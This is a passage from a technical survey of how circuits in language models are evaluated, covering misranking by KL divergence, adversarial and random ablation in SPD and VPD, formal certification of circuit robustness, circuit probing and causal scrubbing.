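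| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The learned masks had the lowest rate under resampling, but following the score under zeros cost them the most agreement.

Scoring the right answer instead of the whole distribution didn't help much. Across all four methods, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling. The logit difference misranked 16.4%, and the difference in probability between right and wrong answers misranked 17.6%.

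#### How serious the misranking is

These rates include pairs with equal agreement, which can't count as misranked. Without those ties, the circuit with the lower KL divergence was the worse one in about 21% of pairs under resampling and 49% under zeros, compared with 50% by chance.

The figure for zeros, however, compares two different tests, because $Q$ still uses resampling. Someone who thinks, as Yu and colleagues do, that a circuit should work with everything else set to zero could reply that selecting by KL divergence gives the right circuit and $Q$ is the wrong standard. The resampling figure is fairer because both scores use the same kind of replacement.

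Under resampling, most of the losses were small, and the median misranked pair differed by 0.67 points. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more. The two scores also come from different prompts, so some small reversals would occur by chance even if both scores measured the same thing.

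The scores can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" only 55%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 45% changes the answer, but its KL divergence is close to zero. A circuit that gives "Mary" 95% keeps the answer but has a KL divergence of 0.69. The first circuit is much closer to the model's prediction, yet the second does better on $Q$. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can diverge near such decision boundaries.

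$Q$ measures behaviour under ablation, so it too is subject to context distortion. It tests whether the circuit gives the model's answers on new prompts, which a correct circuit should do, but not whether the circuit produces those answers in the same way as the model.

On nine of their ten small models with known circuits, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. On the tenth, they tied at 100%. The EAP-IG circuits may well contain the important parts of the known ones. But if $Q$ measured closeness to the true mechanism, no circuit should score higher than the known one.

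#### Restoring the original signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the discovery experiments. In each pair, the two circuits' agreement differed by at least half a point, and the worse circuit had the lower KL divergence on both the validation and test prompts. Half of the pairs used resampling, and the rest were split between means and zeros.

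They left both circuits unchanged but gave some of the excluded edges the activations they would carry in the intact model on the same prompt. They restored between 80% and 5% of the components' excluded inputs, with ten random selections at each of five levels. They counted a selection as a repair only if it gave the better circuit the lower KL divergence on both sets of prompts.

They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% was enough, typically 17 edges into a single component. Resampling can therefore disturb a circuit too, even though it uses real activations from another prompt, and the ranking can depend on a small part of the model outside the circuit.

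This is good evidence that the KL divergence's ranking depends on the replacements. It is weaker evidence that the replacements caused the original ranking to be wrong, because the search could try up to 50 times to reverse each ranking. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. Confirming the repair on new prompts shows that it isn't specific to the first set, but not that the restored signals were special. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would be to start with pairs that the KL divergence ranks correctly and see how often the same search makes it rank the worse circuit higher.

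Restored signals can also contain information that the circuit doesn't compute. In the example with $p$ and $q$, restoring $g$ makes $p$ look better, but a complete account of the model would also have to include where $g$ comes from. Geng and colleagues therefore use restoration only to diagnose the problem. They suggest that future methods represent the signals a circuit depends on and test whether the parts that supply them belong in the circuit.

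### Looking at the worst prompts

An average over prompts can look good even if the circuit fails badly on some of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for these failures in the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts and measured the KL divergence for all million pairs.

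| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompts often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit may become active in these contexts. In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the replacement activations came from the same function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it.

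The Greater-Than circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. Those cases were the worst because the original prompt had a late starting year such as 94, which allows few continuations, while the usual counterfactual allows nearly all of them.

Both the averages and the maxima are high. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%. One likely reason for the high divergences is that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the prompts freely, so an IOI counterfactual could have a different place and object as well as different names. The replacements then changed much more than the information the circuit is supposed to explain. Some of these failures may therefore come from context distortion rather than from parts missing from the circuit.

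Finding the rare failures takes far fewer than a million pairs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that with 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt the researcher samples. The IOI dataset they used has only eight objects, so testing on it can't reveal how the circuit handles any other object.

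Some extreme scores on single prompts are artefacts of the measure. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a common score that divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, the error rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to about 80 when they allowed more. The worst errors usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. Dividing by such a small number can also inflate the percentages that Miller and colleagues measured on IOI. The KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, so this doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found.

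Wu and colleagues also give a reason to distrust averages over differently worded prompts. When they found a separate circuit for each subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many edges, but circuits from different groups shared almost none. They saw similar differences between templates on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. A mask trained on a mixture of templates may therefore combine several circuits that the model never uses together, and still have a low average KL divergence. Training a separate mask for each template and testing it on the others would expose this problem.

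## Objectives that ask for more than matching outputs

A matching loss compares the intact model with a single altered version, in which everything outside the circuit is fully ablated. A circuit can pass this comparison even if it omits a redundant route, or because the effects of several ablations cancel out. Researchers have tried to rule out such circuits by adding more altered versions to the comparison or checking activations inside the network.

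### Making the rest of the model fail

In their method, DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues train the circuit and its complement together. The complement is the network that results from reversing every switch. If $m$ is the circuit's mask and there are $K$ possible answers, the completeness term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log q_{1-m}(y_k \mid x_i)$$

where $q_{1-m}$ is the complement's output distribution. The term is lowest when the complement gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, its minimum is 0.69 per prompt. It rises to 1.20 if the complement gives the right answer 90%, and also if it gives the wrong answer 90%.

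DiscoGP adds this term to two others, a loss on the intact model's top answer and a size penalty. Each training step therefore needs an extra run of the network for the circuit's complement.

The term penalises a circuit that contains only one of two parallel routes, because the other route stays in the complement.

Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of each circuit and its complement on three tasks, with everything removed set to zero:

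| Method | Agreement: circuit | Agreement: complement | IOI: circuit | IOI: complement | Facts: circuit | Facts: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 98.0% | 26.0% | 100% | 49.2% | 98.5% | 0.31% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 95.5% | 21.0% | 100% | 57.5% | 96.6% | 0.34% |
| Mask over weights | 96.5% | 39.0% | 98.4% | 50.0% | 98.2% | 0.68% |
| Mask over heads and MLPs | 95.7% | 43.9% | 99.2% | 57.8% | 96.1% | 0.61% |
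| ACDC | 85.2% | 54.6% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 0.1% | 5.00% |

DiscoGP's complements did worst on grammatical agreement. But on IOI, all five complements scored between 49% and 58%, even though one circuit kept 71% of the model's weights and another kept about 2% of its weights and edges. ACDC's complement was also close to chance, even though ACDC's search has no completeness term and its circuit couldn't do IOI when run alone.

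Very different circuits can satisfy the completeness term because each only has to include something that every route needs. For example, if all the routes depend on an early MLP to recognise names, the complement of any circuit containing that MLP's outgoing edges will fail at the task. The term then doesn't favour one set of later edges over another. Removing a thousand edges might also damage the model in ways unrelated to the task, so it would help to compare the result with that of removing random sets of the same size.

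The completeness term doesn't detect cancellation either. In the toy model with zero ablation, the matching loss on the clean prompt wrongly selected $a$ alone. The complement contains $b$ and $c$, which contribute +1 and −1, so it assigns each name a probability of exactly 50%. The circuit $\{a\}$ therefore gets the best possible completeness score.

### Ablating the unneeded parts by random amounts

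The circuit $\{a\}$ matches the toy model only if $b$ and $c$ are switched off by the same amount. If $b$ is fully off and $c$ is half on, the output changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses this kind of partial ablation in its training objective.

Their method, SPD, splits each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, instead of using heads and MLPs as the units. Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. SPD trains the subcomponents along with a small network that predicts how much each one matters on a given input. This prediction, the causal importance $g_c(x)$, ranges from 0 to 1. It can differ from one input to the next, whereas a circuit mask usually has one setting for a whole dataset.

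The importance doesn't serve directly as the mask. SPD draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can take any value from off to fully on. If $W$ is the original set of weights and $W'(x,r)$ is the masked set, the main terms of the loss are

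$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[D\big(f(x\mid W'(x,r)),\, f(x\mid W)\big)\Big] + \beta\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

where $D$ can be the KL divergence. The second term pushes the importances towards zero. Another term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, and another repeats the comparison with one layer masked at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that one random draw per training step was enough.

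SPD has been tested on small networks whose mechanisms were known. One compresses five input features into two dimensions, with a separate column of weights for each feature. SPD recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their lengths to within about 1%. It also worked on a network with 40 features in ten dimensions. In a network that used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, it found a separate subcomponent of the input weights for each function. That result depended on the penalty weight, because several subcomponents were important for the same function when it was too low. When it was too high, the importances fell well below 1 and the outputs no longer matched the original network's.

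### Searching for the worst ablation

Random ablations test the average case, and an average can hide a serious failure. For each circuit in the toy model, we can compute the matching loss on the clean prompt plus the usual penalty of 0.01 per component, using three ways of ablating the rest:

| Components kept | Fully off | Random amounts | Worst amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | **0.010** | **0.016** | 0.057 |
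| $a, b$ | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| $a, c$ | 0.067 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| $a, b, c$ | 0.030 | 0.030 | **0.030** |

Random ablation adds only 0.006 to the loss of $\{a\}$, so $\{a\}$ still has the lowest total. The worst ablation, which turns $b$ off and leaves $c$ fully on, adds 0.047, and the best circuit then contains all three components. With an ordinary matching loss, that circuit was best only when the counterfactual prompt was included. With random ablation, all three components would stay only if the penalty fell below about 0.003 per component.

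Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a search for the worst ablation to SPD. They call the new method VPD. Its adversarial loss is

$$\max_{r}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b\mid W),\, f(x_b\mid W'(x_b,r))\big)$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch. An optimiser, the adversary, adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the outputs differ as much as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to keep the outputs the same. VPD also retains the random ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary because, without it, they could find permitted ablations that did worse than random ones.

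They illustrate what this excludes with a fake decomposition. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, tune it to give the model's output on that text, and call it unimportant on all the others. One last component would make all the components sum to the real weights. With the unimportant components fully off, the outputs would match the model's, but the components would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model. Turning some of the supposedly unimportant components back on would generally disrupt the output, so the fake decomposition would fail.

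#### Why the adversary shares its choices across texts

An adversary that could choose a different ablation for every text would also reject good decompositions. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons if the circuits overlap, but each inactive circuit then adds a little noise on any one text. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Most of the noise cancels, so the total is typically about 1 in size. An adversary could raise it to about 50 by ablating every circuit whose noise is negative on that text, even though the model doesn't rely on any of those circuits.

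On another text, the signs will be different, so the 5,000 or so circuits left on will be a random mixture of positive and negative, and their total will be only about 0.7 in size. If the adversary has to use the same ablation for the whole batch, it can't gain much from this noise. It can still exploit parts that cancel in the same way on every text, like $b$ and $c$ on prompts similar to the clean one.

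Bushnaq and colleagues also give a practical reason for sharing the same ablation across texts. A researcher who removes a model's knowledge of biology will apply the same ablation to every text, so an ablation that causes problems on only one text matters little.

During training, each slot in the batch has its own set of ablation choices, which carries over from one batch to the next. The adversary updates these choices three times per batch. Each batch puts a new text in the slot, which makes it harder to tune the choices to any one text. Carrying the choices over takes less compute than restarting the search for every batch, but the adversary could get stuck, so the evaluation uses a new adversary. The evaluation also shares the ablation across the batch.

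#### How well the decomposition held up

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. They then measured the KL divergence from the intact model under increasingly long adversarial searches:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
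|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

If the intact model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the masked model gave that token a probability of about 44%. At 160 steps, almost none of the original prediction remains. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that they don't know how much robustness is necessary.

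It also loses some performance without an adversary. The intact model's average loss on new text was 2.71. Random ablation raised the loss to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. Completely removing all subcomponents with zero importance raised it to 2.94.

The same idea could work for an ordinary circuit mask, with the parts outside the circuit ablated by random or adversarial amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues think existing circuit masks are very unlikely to pass such a test, because training used only the final mask settings. The interpretability researcher who blamed cancelling ablations for the small circuits in the replication of Gao and colleagues' work suggested this change to the pruning method.

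Neither random nor adversarial ablation reveals when a circuit omits a redundant route. If either of two routes is enough to produce the right output, a circuit containing only one of them will produce it however the other is ablated. The completeness term would penalise that circuit, but it doesn't detect the cancellation that adversarial ablation does.

### Proving a limit on the change

An adversarial search that finds no bad ablation doesn't prove that none exists. For example, stopping VPD's search at 20 steps would have missed the much larger divergences at 160. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verification software to prove that no replacement in a given range changes the output by more than a fixed amount.

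Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be a continuous region of inputs and $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$ the set of activations that the parts outside the circuit can take on those inputs. A circuit $C$ is patching-robust if, for every reference input $x_j$,

$$\big\|f_C(x_j\mid \alpha) - f_G(x_j)\big\| \le \delta \quad\text{for all } \alpha\in\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{Z})$$

Here $f_G$ is the full network, $\alpha$ is the set of replacement activations and $\delta$ is the largest change allowed. To check this, Hadad and colleagues combine two copies of the network. One runs on any input in $\mathcal{Z}$ and supplies the replacements, and the other runs the circuit on $x_j$. The verifier then bounds the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's.

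They go through the parts one at a time and delete each one that the circuit can lose while still meeting the condition, rather than training a mask. They compared this with the same search using zeros or means on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Circuit size is the average number of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others. "Robust" is the share of circuits that met the condition above.

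| Dataset | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 100% |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 100% |

The certified circuits had to score 100%, because the search rejected any deletion that the verifier couldn't certify. Their size is the more informative result. They were about as large as the other circuits, and slightly smaller on MNIST. So at least in these networks, the ordinary searches often returned a fragile circuit when a robust one of similar size existed.

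Hadad and colleagues can also certify that a circuit agrees with the network when the input changes slightly. When they fixed the removed parts at zero, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from an ordinary search had this property, depending on the dataset.

Certification can also make the search itself more reliable. Suppose a search on the toy model's clean prompt replaces deleted components with zeros and may change the logit difference by at most 0.5. Deleting either $b$ or $c$ changes it by 1, so a search that deletes one component at a time stops with all three, even though deleting both would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the condition is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to an acceptable circuit never makes it unacceptable. Requiring both of their guarantees gives a monotonic condition if the replacements cover at least the same inputs and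 can mix activations from different inputs. The search then ends with a circuit from which no set of parts can be removed without breaking the condition, though a smaller circuit made of different parts might still exist.

The main drawback is computation time. A search with zeros or means took less than a second on average, while the certified search took from about three minutes on TaxiNet to an hour and a half on CIFAR-10. The networks were small vision models from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The proof also covers only the inputs in $\mathcal{Z}$. Because it concerns only the output, a circuit that contains just one of two redundant routes can still pass.

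### Keeping the intact model's scaling

Researchers can also constrain what happens inside the masked network. One modest constraint is to freeze the scaling factors in its layer norms, as in the replication of Gao and colleagues' work. A layer norm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, and that size shrinks when a mask sets most of the network to zero.

Suppose the intact model's final stream has size 10 and contains 2 units in the direction that favours the right answer. Normalisation divides by the size, so the value in that direction becomes 0.2. A circuit might supply 0.5 units in a stream whose size has fallen to 1. Its value is then 0.5, and it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. If the researcher freezes the scaling factor at the intact model's 10, the same circuit has a value of only 0.05, and the mask has to keep more of the parts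 that contribute to the answer.

In the replication, freezing enlarged the circuits but improved generalisation in only one of the two models. The researcher tuned the pruning settings separately for each model and suspects that luck in those settings may explain the difference. Freezing controls only how much the network rescales its activations, so a circuit can still reach the right answer by a different computation.

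The researcher who proposed partial ablation for circuit pruning suggested that it might make freezing unnecessary. A circuit that depends on a small residual stream should do worse when some of the parts outside it are turned back on and the stream grows again.

### Asking a component to compute a particular variable

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) trains a mask without using the model's final output. The researcher first proposes an intermediate variable that the model might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher then trains the mask to select a subset of the neurons in one attention or MLP block whose output depends on that variable.

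The training loss, called the soft nearest neighbours loss, groups the block's output vectors by the variable's value. If $v_i$ is the masked block's output on prompt $i$ and $y_i$ is the variable's value there, the usual form of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\ y_j=y_i} e^{-\mathrm{dist}(v_i,v_j)/T}}{\sum_{j\ne i} e^{-\mathrm{dist}(v_i,v_j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Lepori and colleagues use cosine distance and add a penalty on the number of neurons kept. The loss falls as outputs with the same value of the variable move closer together and outputs with different values move apart. To test the result, they store one output vector for each value and classify new prompts by the nearest stored vector.

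The first experiment used a one-layer transformer trained to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113. The model could do this by squaring both numbers or by multiplying $a+b$ by $a-b$. Circuit probing found $a^2$ and $-b^2$ with near-perfect accuracy but did not find $a+b$ or $a-b$. A separate method for testing causal hypotheses also indicated that the model squares the numbers.

Another model learned $a^2+b$, which doesn't require computing $b^2$. Ordinary probes could still predict $b^2$ with 100% accuracy, because $b^2$ can be calculated from $b$. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, where chance was 50%. This is some evidence that the mask was not just building whatever variable the researcher asked for, as the mask for the nonsense pronoun task did.

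Ablating the supposed $b^2$ circuit also destroyed the model's performance, even though that circuit didn't compute $b^2$. Damage from an ablation is therefore useful evidence only if the circuit has first passed the probing test.

In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found circuits for singular and plural in the attention block of layer 6. Removing them made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and between words such as "himself" and "themselves". The effect also appeared in sentences with an extra distracting noun. Removing the same number of neurons at random did not have this effect. In the larger GPT-2 medium, they found a circuit for the pronouns but not for the verbs.

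Circuit probing uses the researcher's label as its target, so it resembles a task loss for an intermediate step. The masked block's output doesn't have to match the intact block's, so the block could group the prompts correctly but in a different way from the intact model. Lepori and colleagues say circuit probing can provide positive evidence that a model computes something but can't yet show that a real-world system doesn't compute it.

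### Testing what every part is supposed to mean

A circuit identifies which parts of a model matter, but a full explanation also covers what information each part carries. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests both. If an activation represents only one property of the prompt, replacing it with the activation from any other prompt with the same property should make no difference. If a part is irrelevant, its activation can come from any prompt. The test makes together all the replacements that a proposed explanation allows, working backwards from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance survives.

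Suppose one explanation of the toy model is that $a$ and $c$ each depend on which name is correct and $b$ is irrelevant. If the dataset contains only the clean and counterfactual prompts, every replacement this explanation allows leaves the output unchanged. Now suppose a second explanation uses the same parts but says that $a$ depends only on whether the sentence contains two names. Both prompts contain two names, so the value of $a$ can be taken from either one. Half the time it will favour the wrong name, and the average KL divergence rises from 0 to about 1.07. An ordinary matching loss is the same for both explanations because they use the same circuit.

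A useful explanation can still fail under resampling, because activations usually carry some information that the explanation doesn't mention, and resampling scrambles all of it at once. Suppose the explanation leaves out $n$ independent parts, each adding a small amount to the output with variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts. Replacing these parts with their means gives an error variance of $n\sigma^2$, since only the original variation is lost. Replacing them with values from random prompts doubles this to $2n\sigma^2$, because the new values add their own variation. The replacements can also combine activations that never occur together on a real prompt.

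Language models show a similar gap between using means and using resampled values as replacements. On IOI, Li and Janson's figures imply that the best 1,000-edge circuit had about three times the KL divergence when the replacements were activations from random prompts rather than means. The extra variation in resampled values may also help explain why Gao and colleagues' circuits did poorly on even part of causal scrubbing.

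Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient if the explanation is vague. If the explanation is that every activation depends on the entire prompt, no replacements are allowed, so it passes perfectly. Researchers have to judge how much an explanation rules out as well as how well it scores. A trained mask doesn't specify what its parts represent, so someone has to supply that interpretation before causal scrubbing can test it.
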